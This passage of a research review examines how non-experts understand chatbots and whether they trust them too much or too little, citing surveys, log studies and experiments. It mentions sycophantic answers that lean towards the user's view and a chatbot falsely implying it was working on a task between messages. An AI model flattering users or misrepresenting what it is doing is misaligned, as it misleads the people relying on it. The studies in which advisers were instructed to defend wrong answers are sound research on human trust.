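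These slips matter for the mental models method because a researcher who compares lay beliefs with a slogan will mark some sensible beliefs as errors and miss some real errors. Lin's taxonomy is a better standard, but it is one author's analysis and does not measure how many people hold each belief.

### Where an answer comes from

CNTI interviewed adults in the United States and India who used a chatbot at least once a week and followed the news. The interviewees shared their screens and talked through what they were doing. One in India called chatbots "nothing but a library" of information that humans had stored, and others thought they collected data from sources such as Google and YouTube. Both ideas resemble the database belief. Most interviewees assumed that a chatbot's text would match the sources it cited. Many judged whether an answer was credible by the names of the linked sites,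 without opening the links. An American said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

Some interviewees told the chatbot to use only "verified" or "evidence-based" references. This could help the chatbot choose better pages, but it might still report them inaccurately. CNTI gives no counts for most of these beliefs because it chose its sample for variety, so the sample cannot show how common each one is.

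Even experienced users often have only a loose idea of where a chatbot's answers come from. *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 16 regular users did four search tasks on four versions of a chatbot that revealed different amounts about the search. The study combined interviews with think-aloud sessions because people find it hard to describe a mental model directly. Most participants' mental models were too abstract to explain why a particular search turned out as it did. Some participants described the chatbot's information as both a loose body of text and a structured database. The participants came from the researchers' own networks and rated their technical knowledge at about 8 out of 10 on average, so the general public's understanding is probably no more precise.

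Focus groups help explain how people form these ideas. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) found that people interpret terms such as "machine learning", draw conclusions from their own conversations with chatbots, and compare chatbots with familiar objects. Each method can mislead. Comparing a chatbot to a library, for example, conveys the breadth of its material but not that it may make up an answer when it lacks the information.

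Programmers make similar assumptions. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which programmers thought that chatbots work from a database. The researchers then looked for mistaken expectations in 500 Python programming conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs from 2023 and 2024. The WildChat chatbot could not search the web, run code or remember earlier sessions, so asking it to do any of these could indicate a misconception.

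The researchers excluded 92 conversations that were not in English or not about Python. In 50 of the remaining 408, or about 12%, at least two researchers agreed on a possible misconception. The most common, in 20 conversations, was that the chatbot could access the web. For instance, one user gave it a link to a dataset and asked for a program to process it. In 14 conversations, users asked the chatbot to find errors that appear only when a program runs, and in four they asked it to run code.

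The 12% is a rough figure. When three other members of the team labelled a sample of the flagged conversations, their agreement with the original labels was between 0.43 and 0.50 on a scale where researchers usually want at least 0.67. They often could not tell whether a user was mistaken or trying something out. For example, a user who asks a chatbot to "remove all errors" may think it can run the program, or may hope a firm instruction will get a better answer. Logs also don't show beliefs that don't affect what people type, such as the belief that ordinary answers come from a database.

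Such expectations can also become correct when the product changes. OpenAI added a tool for running Python in 2023, first as an option for paying subscribers and later by default. Until it became the default, whether a request reflected a misconception could depend on whether the user had the tool.

### What people take as a sign of a reliable answer

Neither Searchlight nor the student survey asked what people infer from a chatbot's confident tone, so the evidence is indirect. CNTI's interviewees treated a list of sources as a sign of accuracy. O'Brien and colleagues collected examples from their own experience and from a workshop of about 45 software researchers. One colleague believed that uploading a data file would prevent a chatbot from hallucinating about that data. A developer asked a chatbot why it had suggested some code and expected an accurate account of its reasoning. These anecdotes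 show that the beliefs exist, even among people who work with software, but not how common they are.

Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States and interviewed 12 of them. They asked about "deceptive" responses, meaning false or misleading information that the system gives without any intention to deceive. The most common kinds were oversimplified answers, which 54% of users had encountered, and outdated information, which 42% had. About 52% said they sometimes received deceptive information, 41% rarely and 7% very frequently.

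The survey included only people who had already met deceptive responses, so it cannot measure what share of all users have noticed errors. It also covers only the errors that users noticed. People who know a subject can easily tell when an answer is too simple or out of date, but they may not notice a convincing invention about an unfamiliar subject. Similarly, one CNTI interviewee received last year's football schedule and another noticed that every linked article was months old, and both already knew enough to spot the problem. Users who judge a chatbot by the errors they remember may therefore think of it as a slightly old or shallow reference book and not expect it to invent a source.

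Many people know that chatbots make mistakes. Well over half of CNTI's interviewees recalled getting inaccurate information, although few could describe a specific case. They tended to check an answer when it contradicted what they already thought or when the stakes were high. Checking when the stakes are high follows the checking rule, but checking when an answer contradicts prior beliefs only catches errors that seem wrong to the user. Sycophancy makes this habit less reliable, because users have no reason to check a false answer that matches their opinion.

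### What a chatbot remembers

Lin describes two opposite errors about memory. Some people think the model keeps a record of every conversation and uses it to learn about them. Others think each reply starts from nothing. Which belief is closer to the truth depends on the product's memory features.

O'Brien and colleagues found possible errors of the first kind in four of the 50 flagged conversations. In the clearest, a user wrote "from the previous programming problem you solved please redo it", although the chatbot had no access to that session. In an anecdote from one of the researchers, a chatbot told a user that a task would take several weeks, and the user came back weeks later to ask how it was going. The chatbot did no work between messages, but its own statement had led the user to believe it did. That belief would be less clearly wrong today, because some agents continue a task after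 the user has left.

*Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had used chatbots about where they thought their personal data went. Each participant went through most of a hotel booking with Google's Gemini and Google's own hotel service, and with ChatGPT and a service from the travel company Expedia, then drew a diagram of where the data went. Participants had simpler and more consistent pictures of the ChatGPT and Expedia arrangement and trusted it more, even though it involved an additional company. Studies usually find that people trust a company's own services more than outside ones. The simpler picture may have reassured participants because it contained fewer places where something could go wrong.

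The study was about privacy, so it does not show whether people think a chatbot remembers their corrections. That belief matters more for accuracy, because someone who expects the model to have learned from a correction has less reason to check the same point next time.

### Whose interests an answer serves

In the expert model, a chatbot's answers partly reflect what human raters preferred and what graders rewarded. None of the interview studies found non-experts who believed anything closely resembling this. CNTI's interviewees disagreed about bias, but mainly about whether chatbots take sides in politics or favour particular products. Two Americans believed that chatbots cannot give biased information, one because chatbots "don't have an opinion". An Indian interviewee used the AI search engine Perplexity to avoid the "one-sided opinions" of officials and news channels. At least one person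 worried that a chatbot might promote products without disclosing a financial interest.

The belief that chatbots are neutral has some basis, since a chatbot can summarise several viewpoints and does not own shares or stand for election. But its training data includes much of the same journalism that these interviewees distrusted, and its answers can also lean towards the user's own view, whatever their politics. A user who watches only for political slant would not notice that the chatbot was leaning their way, because the answer would seem fair to them.

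Non-experts disagree about who is responsible when a chatbot misleads someone. In the survey by Zhan and colleagues, 50% held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible for misleading output, 21% held ChatGPT itself responsible, and 10% held users responsible. When an Air Canada chatbot misinformed a customer, a Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was separately responsible and held the airline liable. In Searchlight's survey, a third of adults thought programmers had written rules for how the AI writes, and a fifth thought chatbots follow prewritten responses. People with either belief could reasonably assume that somebody had approved the answer before they saw it, although the survey did not ask about this.

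### Whether people think chatbots have minds

People often say that a chatbot "knows" or "thinks", but the words alone are poor evidence of what they believe. CNTI found that some interviewees used these words as shorthand, while for others the words contributed to a real misunderstanding. Interviewees who compared chatbots with people often assumed that a chatbot had "read" and "understood" the pages it cited. This assumption affects whether people check an answer because it shapes what they believe about its sources.

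Some students also held both kinds of belief at once. Rismanchian and colleagues used a statistical method to group students with similar answers, and one group, 28% of the sample, combined human-like and search-engine explanations. These students typically answered that a model makes multiplication mistakes while working through the steps, as a person does, and that it finds code by searching a database. They also had high expectations of what chatbots could do. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the public into people who see a chatbot as a machine and people who see it as a person.

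The most detailed measurements come from Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*. In November 2024 they asked 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to rate, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Most participants first watched a short video that presented the models as machines, tools or companions, and the rest watched none. Across all groups, ratings averaged 4.60 for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering, 1.75 for capacities the researchers call emotional, and 1.12 for bodily ones such as feeling tired. The "emotional" capacities included intentions, beliefs, free will and self-awareness.

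These averages do not show how many people think a chatbot has a mind. The average would be 1.75 if three quarters of participants answered 2 and the rest answered 1, in which case almost nobody held the belief strongly, but also if one in eight answered 7 and everyone else answered 1. The cognitive ratings are even harder to interpret because they include "doing computations" and "remembering things", which many chatbots can do in an ordinary sense, so people could rate these items highly without believing that chatbots think like humans.

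The ratings also change easily. Participants who watched the companion video, which lasted less than five minutes, gave an average of 2.15 for emotional capacities, against 1.62 for everyone else. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study of 604 people in August 2025. Some participants may not have had a settled view before the researchers asked. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* likewise describes people forming such beliefs quickly, after a few natural-sounding replies. People also appear to see AI as increasingly human-like over time. Lin cites nationally representative research by Cheng and colleagues that found this trend in the metaphors people use for AI.

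People can attribute a mind to a chatbot without trusting it more. Those who watched the companion video trusted the models' output less than those who watched the video about tools (an average of 4.31 versus 4.77). It is also unclear which ratings should count as errors. Lin argues that current models lack human-like understanding and consciousness, but adds that the taxonomy does not settle whether they genuinely understand or reason. Researchers studying how people decide whether to check an answer can avoid this dispute by asking about consequences, such as whether people think a chatbot would notice its own mistake.

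### What nobody has asked

No national survey appears to have measured the beliefs that matter most in the expert model. Respondents could rate each of the statements below, which cover some of these beliefs, on the five-point scale from "true" to "false".

| Factor | Possible survey statement | What the expert model implies |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "If a chatbot has no information on something, it will tell me." | Often false |
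| Source | "If a chatbot gives a link, the page supports what it wrote." | Not guaranteed |
| Confidence | "A chatbot sounds less sure when it is more likely to be wrong." | Only weakly true |
| Memory | "If I correct a chatbot, it will not repeat the mistake in other people's conversations." | False, unless a later version learns from the correction |
| Motives | "A chatbot is more likely to agree with me if I give my opinion first." | Often true |
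| Mind | "A chatbot can tell me how it really reached its answer." | Unreliable |

This wording is a starting point to refine through interviews about decisions people have made with a chatbot. The survey would also have to specify the product, since the right response to a statement about sources can depend on whether the chatbot searched the web. Watching people use a chatbot could reveal beliefs they find hard to put into words. For example, in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026), 254 people in the United States investigated whether a chatbot gave problematic or unfair responses.

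Future studies also need different participants. Existing studies rely heavily on students, programmers, online panels and people who already use chatbots. They provide little evidence about older adults who never open a chatbot but read the AI summary above their search results. These readers may have even less reason to distinguish search from text generation, because the summary appears on the page they already use to look things up.

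## Evidence that people trust chatbots too much

To prove that people trust chatbots too much, a study has to compare how confident people are in a set of answers with how many of those answers are right. Mistaken beliefs about how chatbots work don't prove it, because a person can believe that chatbots look up their answers in a database and still check every answer that matters.

### What counts as overtrust

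The simplest measure of overtrust is average confidence minus accuracy. If people are on average 85% confident in a set of answers and 70% of the answers are right, they overtrust the chatbot on those answers by 15 percentage points. A negative result means undertrust.

Surveys usually measure how much people trust chatbots, but not how often the chatbots are right. In KFF's March poll, most people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it to be reliable. That would be too much trust if the tools got half of these people's questions wrong, but about right if they rarely made mistakes. Frequent use is even weaker evidence of too much trust. Someone who asks a chatbot to reword twenty emails a day depends on it heavily, but can read each email before sending it.

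Accepting a wrong answer does not prove overtrust either. In the restaurant example, where the break-even level was 90%, a person with good reason to be 95% confident should accept the opening hours without checking, even though the hours will occasionally be wrong. A more informative test is whether people treat wrong answers differently from right ones.

### Judging answers by their wording

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 301 people in the United States each judged 40 answers from a language model. They estimated the probability that each answer was right, using only the question and the model's explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers didn't invent the models' errors, but they chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence. This made the set harder than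 usual, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read ordinary explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, they were clearly overconfident in the models. They were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60 across the three models, where guessing would give 0.5. The models' internal probabilities were a better guide, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did little better than the rest. For GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.600 among people who rated their expertise highly and 0.579 among the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

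The second experiment varied the certainty and length of the explanations. They began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and each kind came in a long version, a short version and a version with no reasons. Readers were less confident in answers that expressed doubt. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which measures how well readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of about nine words.

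The wording in this experiment did not depend on the model's confidence, so the two sometimes matched by chance. When the researchers kept only the ratings where they matched, people's calibration and discrimination both moved closer to the model's. This only simulates a chatbot whose wording always matches its confidence, since no participant used one. Recognising a doubtful answer also does little to help people who have no better source, and the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

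All three models are old. Current models are right much more often, so confidence that was too high for GPT-3.5 might be appropriate for current ones. Newer experiments have used later models, though not the latest, and have mostly measured whether people follow a model's advice rather than how confident they are in it.

### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn how reliable a chatbot is from talking to it. Participants first answered 30 hard two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was given hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer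 and was allowed to make false statements.

On the first four questions, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer. On the fifth, the adviser argued against whatever the participant had answered, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did.

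In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to these conditions. Some had a conversation with the adviser, while others saw only a one-line hint giving the adviser's answer. Each student had already answered the fifth question correctly, with 95% confidence on average, so the adviser always argued for a false answer. The table shows how many students switched to that answer.

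| Form of advice | After a helpful record | After an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive to students as one that had been right four times. The ten-point difference in favour of the adviser that had been wrong could easily be chance. With feedback, students relied much less on that adviser.

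The 67% is hard to interpret because the students who gave up a correct answer for a false one were probably reasonable to switch. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Suppose a student's confident answers are right 55% of the time, and an adviser with four right answers out of four is right 83% of the time, a cautious estimate from such a short record. If their errors are independent, the adviser is right in about 80% of their disagreements.

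The first experiment shows overtrust more clearly. All 123 students received feedback, and the fifth question was one they were unsure of. In the group with the unhelpful adviser, 61% still switched to its answer, although they had just seen it give four wrong answers. Only about 40% would have switched by chance. With two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because the listener can choose the opposite. These students rated the adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so their trust had fallen further than their reliance. The group had only 37 members, so the 61% is imprecise.

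People did resist some falsehoods. During the first four questions of the third experiment, students without feedback who disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But this resistance did not make them warier of the unhelpful adviser on the fifth question. Resistance also depended on people's initial confidence. Across all four experiments, a true claim was only about one percentage point more persuasive than a false one when listeners were 50% confident in their own answer, and about 17 points more persuasive when they were 90% confident. People usually ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, which is when they are least able to notice an error.

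The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using adults recruited online. On the first question, before the advisers had any record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants it disagreed with, while human advisers persuaded 50%. By the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see errors, more than they gain it by seeing successes. The human advisers were a weak comparison because they often knew little about the question and wrote messages about a quarter as long as GPT-5's.

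These percentages are not estimates for ordinary chatbots. GPT-5 never gave up its assigned position in 702 conversations, but a normal product has no instruction to defend a wrong answer and may back down when the user objects. The participants also earned nothing for being right, and each conversation lasted at most five minutes.

### What feedback can and cannot teach

Outside experiments, people rarely get prompt, definite feedback on a chatbot's answers. If a program crashes, the user knows at once that the code was wrong. But someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a job application and isn't hired can't tell whether the advice was bad, and some questions about history or relationships never get a definite answer. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback may be scarcest where relying too much on a chatbot does the most damage.

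Their experiment was also an easy case, because one adviser was always right and the other always wrong. A chatbot with 90% accuracy would get five answers in a row right 59% of the time, and one with 50% accuracy only 3% of the time, so five right answers are strong evidence that a user has the better chatbot. Chatbots with 95% and 85% accuracy would do so 77% and 44% of the time, so the same result is only weak evidence for the more accurate one. Equally strong evidence would require about 26 right answers in a row. Even with good feedback on every answer, a user could therefore take weeks to learn which of two fairly accurate products is better.

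Feedback helps users judge which answers to trust only if they notice a pattern in the chatbot's errors, such as that most concern dates or recent events. Otherwise, it corrects only their average level of trust.

### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or deliberate thought. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a limited task, such as arithmetic to a calculator, but keeps control of the reasoning.

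Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone. Another 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

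Participants with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly.

The last two figures average about 51%, so people did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with no chatbot. But the chatbot increased their confidence more than their accuracy. People working alone were 65% confident in their answers overall, about 20 points more than their results justified. Those with access to the chatbot were 77% confident, about 26 points too much. Confidence did not fall significantly as the number of faulty answers rose.

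In the second experiment, people worked under time pressure, and in the third, they were paid for right answers and got feedback on each answer. The pattern persisted in both. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that feedback reduces reliance on a bad adviser but does not always end it.

The experiments show that people often follow wrong answers, but it is less clear that they stop thinking, as the word "surrender" suggests. The data can't separate participants who work through the puzzle and accept the chatbot's explanation because they find it convincing from those who copy the answer at once. Participants rejected 20% of the wrong answers but only 7% of the right ones, so at least some were scrutinising what they read. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a system that is usually better can be the best choice. Whether surrender amounts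 to overtrust therefore depends on how accurate the system is.

### What overreliance looks like on screen

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people as they did three tasks with a chatbot: ranking items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers, including 11 in the summary and 20 in the travel advice, and the chatbot defended these errors when challenged. Each participant's overreliance score reflected how far the errors affected their finished work.

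People with low scores tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot, and they edited what they pasted. In the ranking task, they read the chatbot's answer and then finished the list on their own. People with high scores went back to the chatbot for one item after another. In the travel task, they pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while people with low scores pasted one to three times a minute.

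Doubting a chatbot's answer helps little if people check it only with the same chatbot. In the ranking task, nine participants with high scores paused and asked the chatbot about the point they doubted, for instance by objecting that there is no air on the moon. The chatbot justified its answer and they accepted it, with one reporting that "it convinced me".

Part of the link between pasting and overreliance is automatic, since anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes its errors. The study also encouraged reliance by instructing participants to use the chatbot and setting a 15-minute limit on each task, which made it difficult to finish without help. The results are therefore more useful for recognising careless use than for estimating how common it is.

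### How people respond in ordinary conversations

Logs of real conversations avoid these artificial conditions. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 98,007 conversations from two collections, one of chats that users had shared publicly and one of chats that users had agreed to contribute. They examined 368,644 user replies that immediately followed a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified each reply as checking (such as asking for a source), challenging (such as proposing a correction) or accepting (carrying on without doing either). Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of cases.

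Questioning 28.7% of answers can be enough if people question the wrong ones. User B in the earlier example did well by checking only 26 answers in 100. If a chatbot gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, a user who questions 28.7% of its answers at random will question about six of the 20 errors, while a user who chooses well could catch all of them. The logs do not record which answers were right, so we cannot tell from them which kind of user is more typical.

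They also leave out much of what people do. A user who checked an answer in another browser tab, found it correct and moved on to the next question counts as accepting it. The last answer in a conversation isn't counted, because no reply follows it, though it may be the one the user acted on. Asking "are you sure?" counts as checking, although it only returns the question to the same chatbot. When the model labelled a reply as checking or challenging, a human reviewer agreed about nine times in ten, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had missed.

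Conversations also varied widely around this average. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged answers in over 70% of exchanges. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than when they wanted help with writing (5%), possibly because a technical answer often fails visibly when the user tries it, so users get feedback without looking for it.

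*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) studied 192 people in the German-speaking world. They reported that they often verified answers that mattered to them professionally or personally, and typically accepted answers to everyday questions. If these reports are accurate, many people already adjust their checking to the stakes, as the checking rule recommends. But participants may be more likely to remember the times they checked, and the study did not test whether the unchecked answers were right.

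### Whether planted errors exaggerate the problem

One objection to the experiments is that their chatbots were wrong far more often than real ones. People learn what to expect from products that are usually right, and then take part in a study where half the answers are false. Someone who is 85% confident in every answer overtrusts a chatbot by 35 percentage points if 50% of its answers are right, but undertrusts it by 5 points if 90% are right. Experiments with so many errors therefore cannot show how much people overtrust chatbots in daily life, or even whether they do so on average.

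The puzzle results of Shaw and Nave show how much the error rate matters. If people respond to right and wrong answers as they did in the first experiment, the share of puzzles they solve is

31.5% + 39.5% × a

where a is the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right. This exceeds the 45.8% that people solve alone whenever a is above about 36%. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, people would solve about 69%. The same habits that look alarming with a faulty chatbot would serve people fairly well with a good one.

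The objection is much weaker against the evidence on discrimination. AUC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it does not depend directly on how many there are of each. Neither does a comparison of how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice.

| Experiment | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment, when people consulted the chatbot | 93% | 80% |
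| Jones and colleagues, first experiment, last question, which people were unsure about | 76% | 82% |
| Jones and colleagues, fourth experiment, last question, which people were confident about (GPT-5 only) | 78% | 63% |

Someone who could perfectly tell right answers from wrong ones would score 100% and 0%. The first row is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.56, close to the 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues found with the models' own errors. Planting the errors is therefore unlikely to be the main reason people miss them. The difficulty of the questions may matter more, since all of these studies used questions that most participants found hard. People probably do better with subjects they know.

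Experiments may also understate the problem because participants know that somebody is observing them, and Jones and colleagues told theirs that the adviser might be wrong. Users at home get fewer reminders that a chatbot can be wrong, and they may pay less attention if they haven't noticed a mistake in months.

The best way to find out whether people trust chatbots too much is to study errors that the models make naturally, but few studies do this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between cars with the help of a language model that sometimes gave incorrect product information. They enjoyed using it more than an ordinary search engine even when their decisions were less accurate. In another study, members of the public used language models to decide what was wrong in ten medical scenarios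 and what to do about it. They did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people using their usual sources. An accurate model therefore does not guarantee good decisions, but overtrust may not be the cause, since people may have left out symptoms or ignored good advice. Blanchard and colleagues note that nearly all studies in this field record whether people relied on an answer, while few measure whether they doubted it.

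If people follow 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers, they make 40 errors per 100 answers when it is wrong half the time, and four when it is wrong 5% of the time. The harm from those four errors depends on what the questions are about. The questions in these experiments were puzzles and trivia, and getting them wrong had no consequences.

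## Evidence that people trust chatbots too little

People trust a chatbot too little when they reject, or never ask for, advice that would have improved their decisions. Whether the advice would help depends on how well they do alone. In the earlier example, user A accepted 100 answers from a chatbot, 20 of them wrong, and lost 240 units, or 12 per wrong answer. Someone who gets 60 of the same questions right without help loses 480 units, so refusing the chatbot doubles the loss. Someone who gets 85 right alone loses only 180 and has good reason not to accept every answer as A did.

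These losses are easy to miss because a person who never asked the chatbot doesn't learn what it would have told them. Someone who acts on a false answer may at least find out eventually.

### Good reasons to refuse

Some people avoid chatbots for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A patient may not want a company to hold their medical history, a lawyer is personally responsible for what they file, and a student may want to learn to write the essay themselves. One way to distinguish these people from those who trust chatbots too little is to ask whether they would use a chatbot if they learned that its answers were more accurate than they thought.

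In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 51% of US adults said they did not use chatbots. Asked for their major reasons, of which they could give several, 60% of these non-users cited lack of interest, 54% concern about their personal information, and 45% distrust of the chatbots' accuracy. About 23% of all adults therefore avoid chatbots at least partly because they distrust their accuracy, but we can't tell from the poll how many of them are wrong to distrust chatbots on the questions they would ask.

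### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The debate about undertrust is older than chatbots. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In the first, 361 participants played an admissions officer and predicted how real business students had ranked in their class. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

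The model was the better choice in every study. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they forecast student success, and 90% to 97% larger in a second task about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results chose it less often than those who had not, even though 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts had watched the model do better. In the first study, seeing the model's errors lowered average confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale. Seeing the larger human errors did not consistently lower confidence in the human.

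Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They measured how far people moved towards a piece of advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, were given 163 pounds as advice, and guessed again. The true weight was 164. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way toward it, and those who thought it was other people's average guess moved 30%. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 in the first case and 149 in the second. Both groups should have moved further, because even one randomly chosen person's advice usually justifies moving about halfway, and this advice was the average of 415 guesses.

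The two results are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that later writers often cite *Algorithm Aversion* as proof that people generally dislike algorithms, although its participants usually preferred the model until they had seen it make mistakes. People also favoured algorithms less when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. In Jones and colleagues' study of chatbots, participants similarly started out relying more on language models than on human advisers. People are therefore most likely to trust chatbots too little when they have seen an error or feel sure of their own judgement.

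### What an AI label does

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional person asked about eggs and cholesterol, chest pain, or freezing eggs to preserve fertility. They randomly varied whether the advice was attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Across the first two topics, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21. The gap was smaller when participants rated whether the person should follow the advice, with 3.36 out of 4 for the human nurse and about 3.2 for each AI.

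The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Participants who read accurate advice that went against common expectations rated it 0.34 points less credible than advice that matched those expectations. For advice about chest pain, the difference was 0.48 points. People who check a chatbot mainly when it contradicts them will therefore also tend to doubt true answers that are surprising.

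An earlier experiment, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, found that people rated advice 0.28 standard deviations less reliable when they believed AI had written it. This is a small effect. If one person reads the advice under a human label and another reads it under an AI label, the first will give the higher rating about 58% of the time. People rated advice attributed to a human working with AI no better than advice attributed to AI alone. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults were also less willing to book an appointment with a doctor who was said to use AI, even for administrative work.

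Rating identical text lower when it is attributed to a chatbot can be reasonable. Readers who cannot judge the text have to rely on its source, and if nurses are right more often than chatbots, the label is useful information. Blind comparisons are better evidence of undertrust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes research in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned who had written them. In another study it describes, students preferred correct AI answers when the source was hidden but favoured the human expert once they saw the labels. However, readers can also dislike the text itself. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that people rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures and could tell the two apart without labels.

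### After a visible error

People differ widely in how much a chatbot's mistakes reduce their trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of participants said fabrications had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small fall and 31% a significant one. A few seem to have learned about fabrication from the survey's example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

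*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted people's comments on several kinds of chatbot error. After a fabrication, 18% expressed distrust, 20% said their trust would depend on how the AI performed in the future, and 20% accepted that AI can make mistakes. After an ordinary factual error, only 9% expressed distrust.

One error usually changes a long record only slightly. If a chatbot has been right 19 times in 20 and gets the next answer wrong, its record falls from 95% to about 90%. The kind of error matters more. An invented court case is a strong reason to check every reference the chatbot gives, but a weak reason to stop using it to correct spelling. A user who already expected occasional fabrications has no reason to change how much they trust the chatbot after seeing one, so the 49% may include people who reacted sensibly as well as people who should have paid more attention.

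### Professionals who override correct advice

Experts have more reason than most people to trust their own judgement, but this sometimes leads them to reject a chatbot's correct answers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. Radiologists who saw its diagnosis gave a different one in 6% to 25% of the cases where GPT-4 was right, depending on the format and on whether the explanation was sound. They also gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 in 25% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, so the experiment shows both too little trust and too much.

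A 2024 trial with 50 doctors, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, found a similar loss. Doctors who could use a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for doctors with only their usual resources, and the difference could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had the model may have ignored good answers, but they may also have asked questions that produced worse ones.

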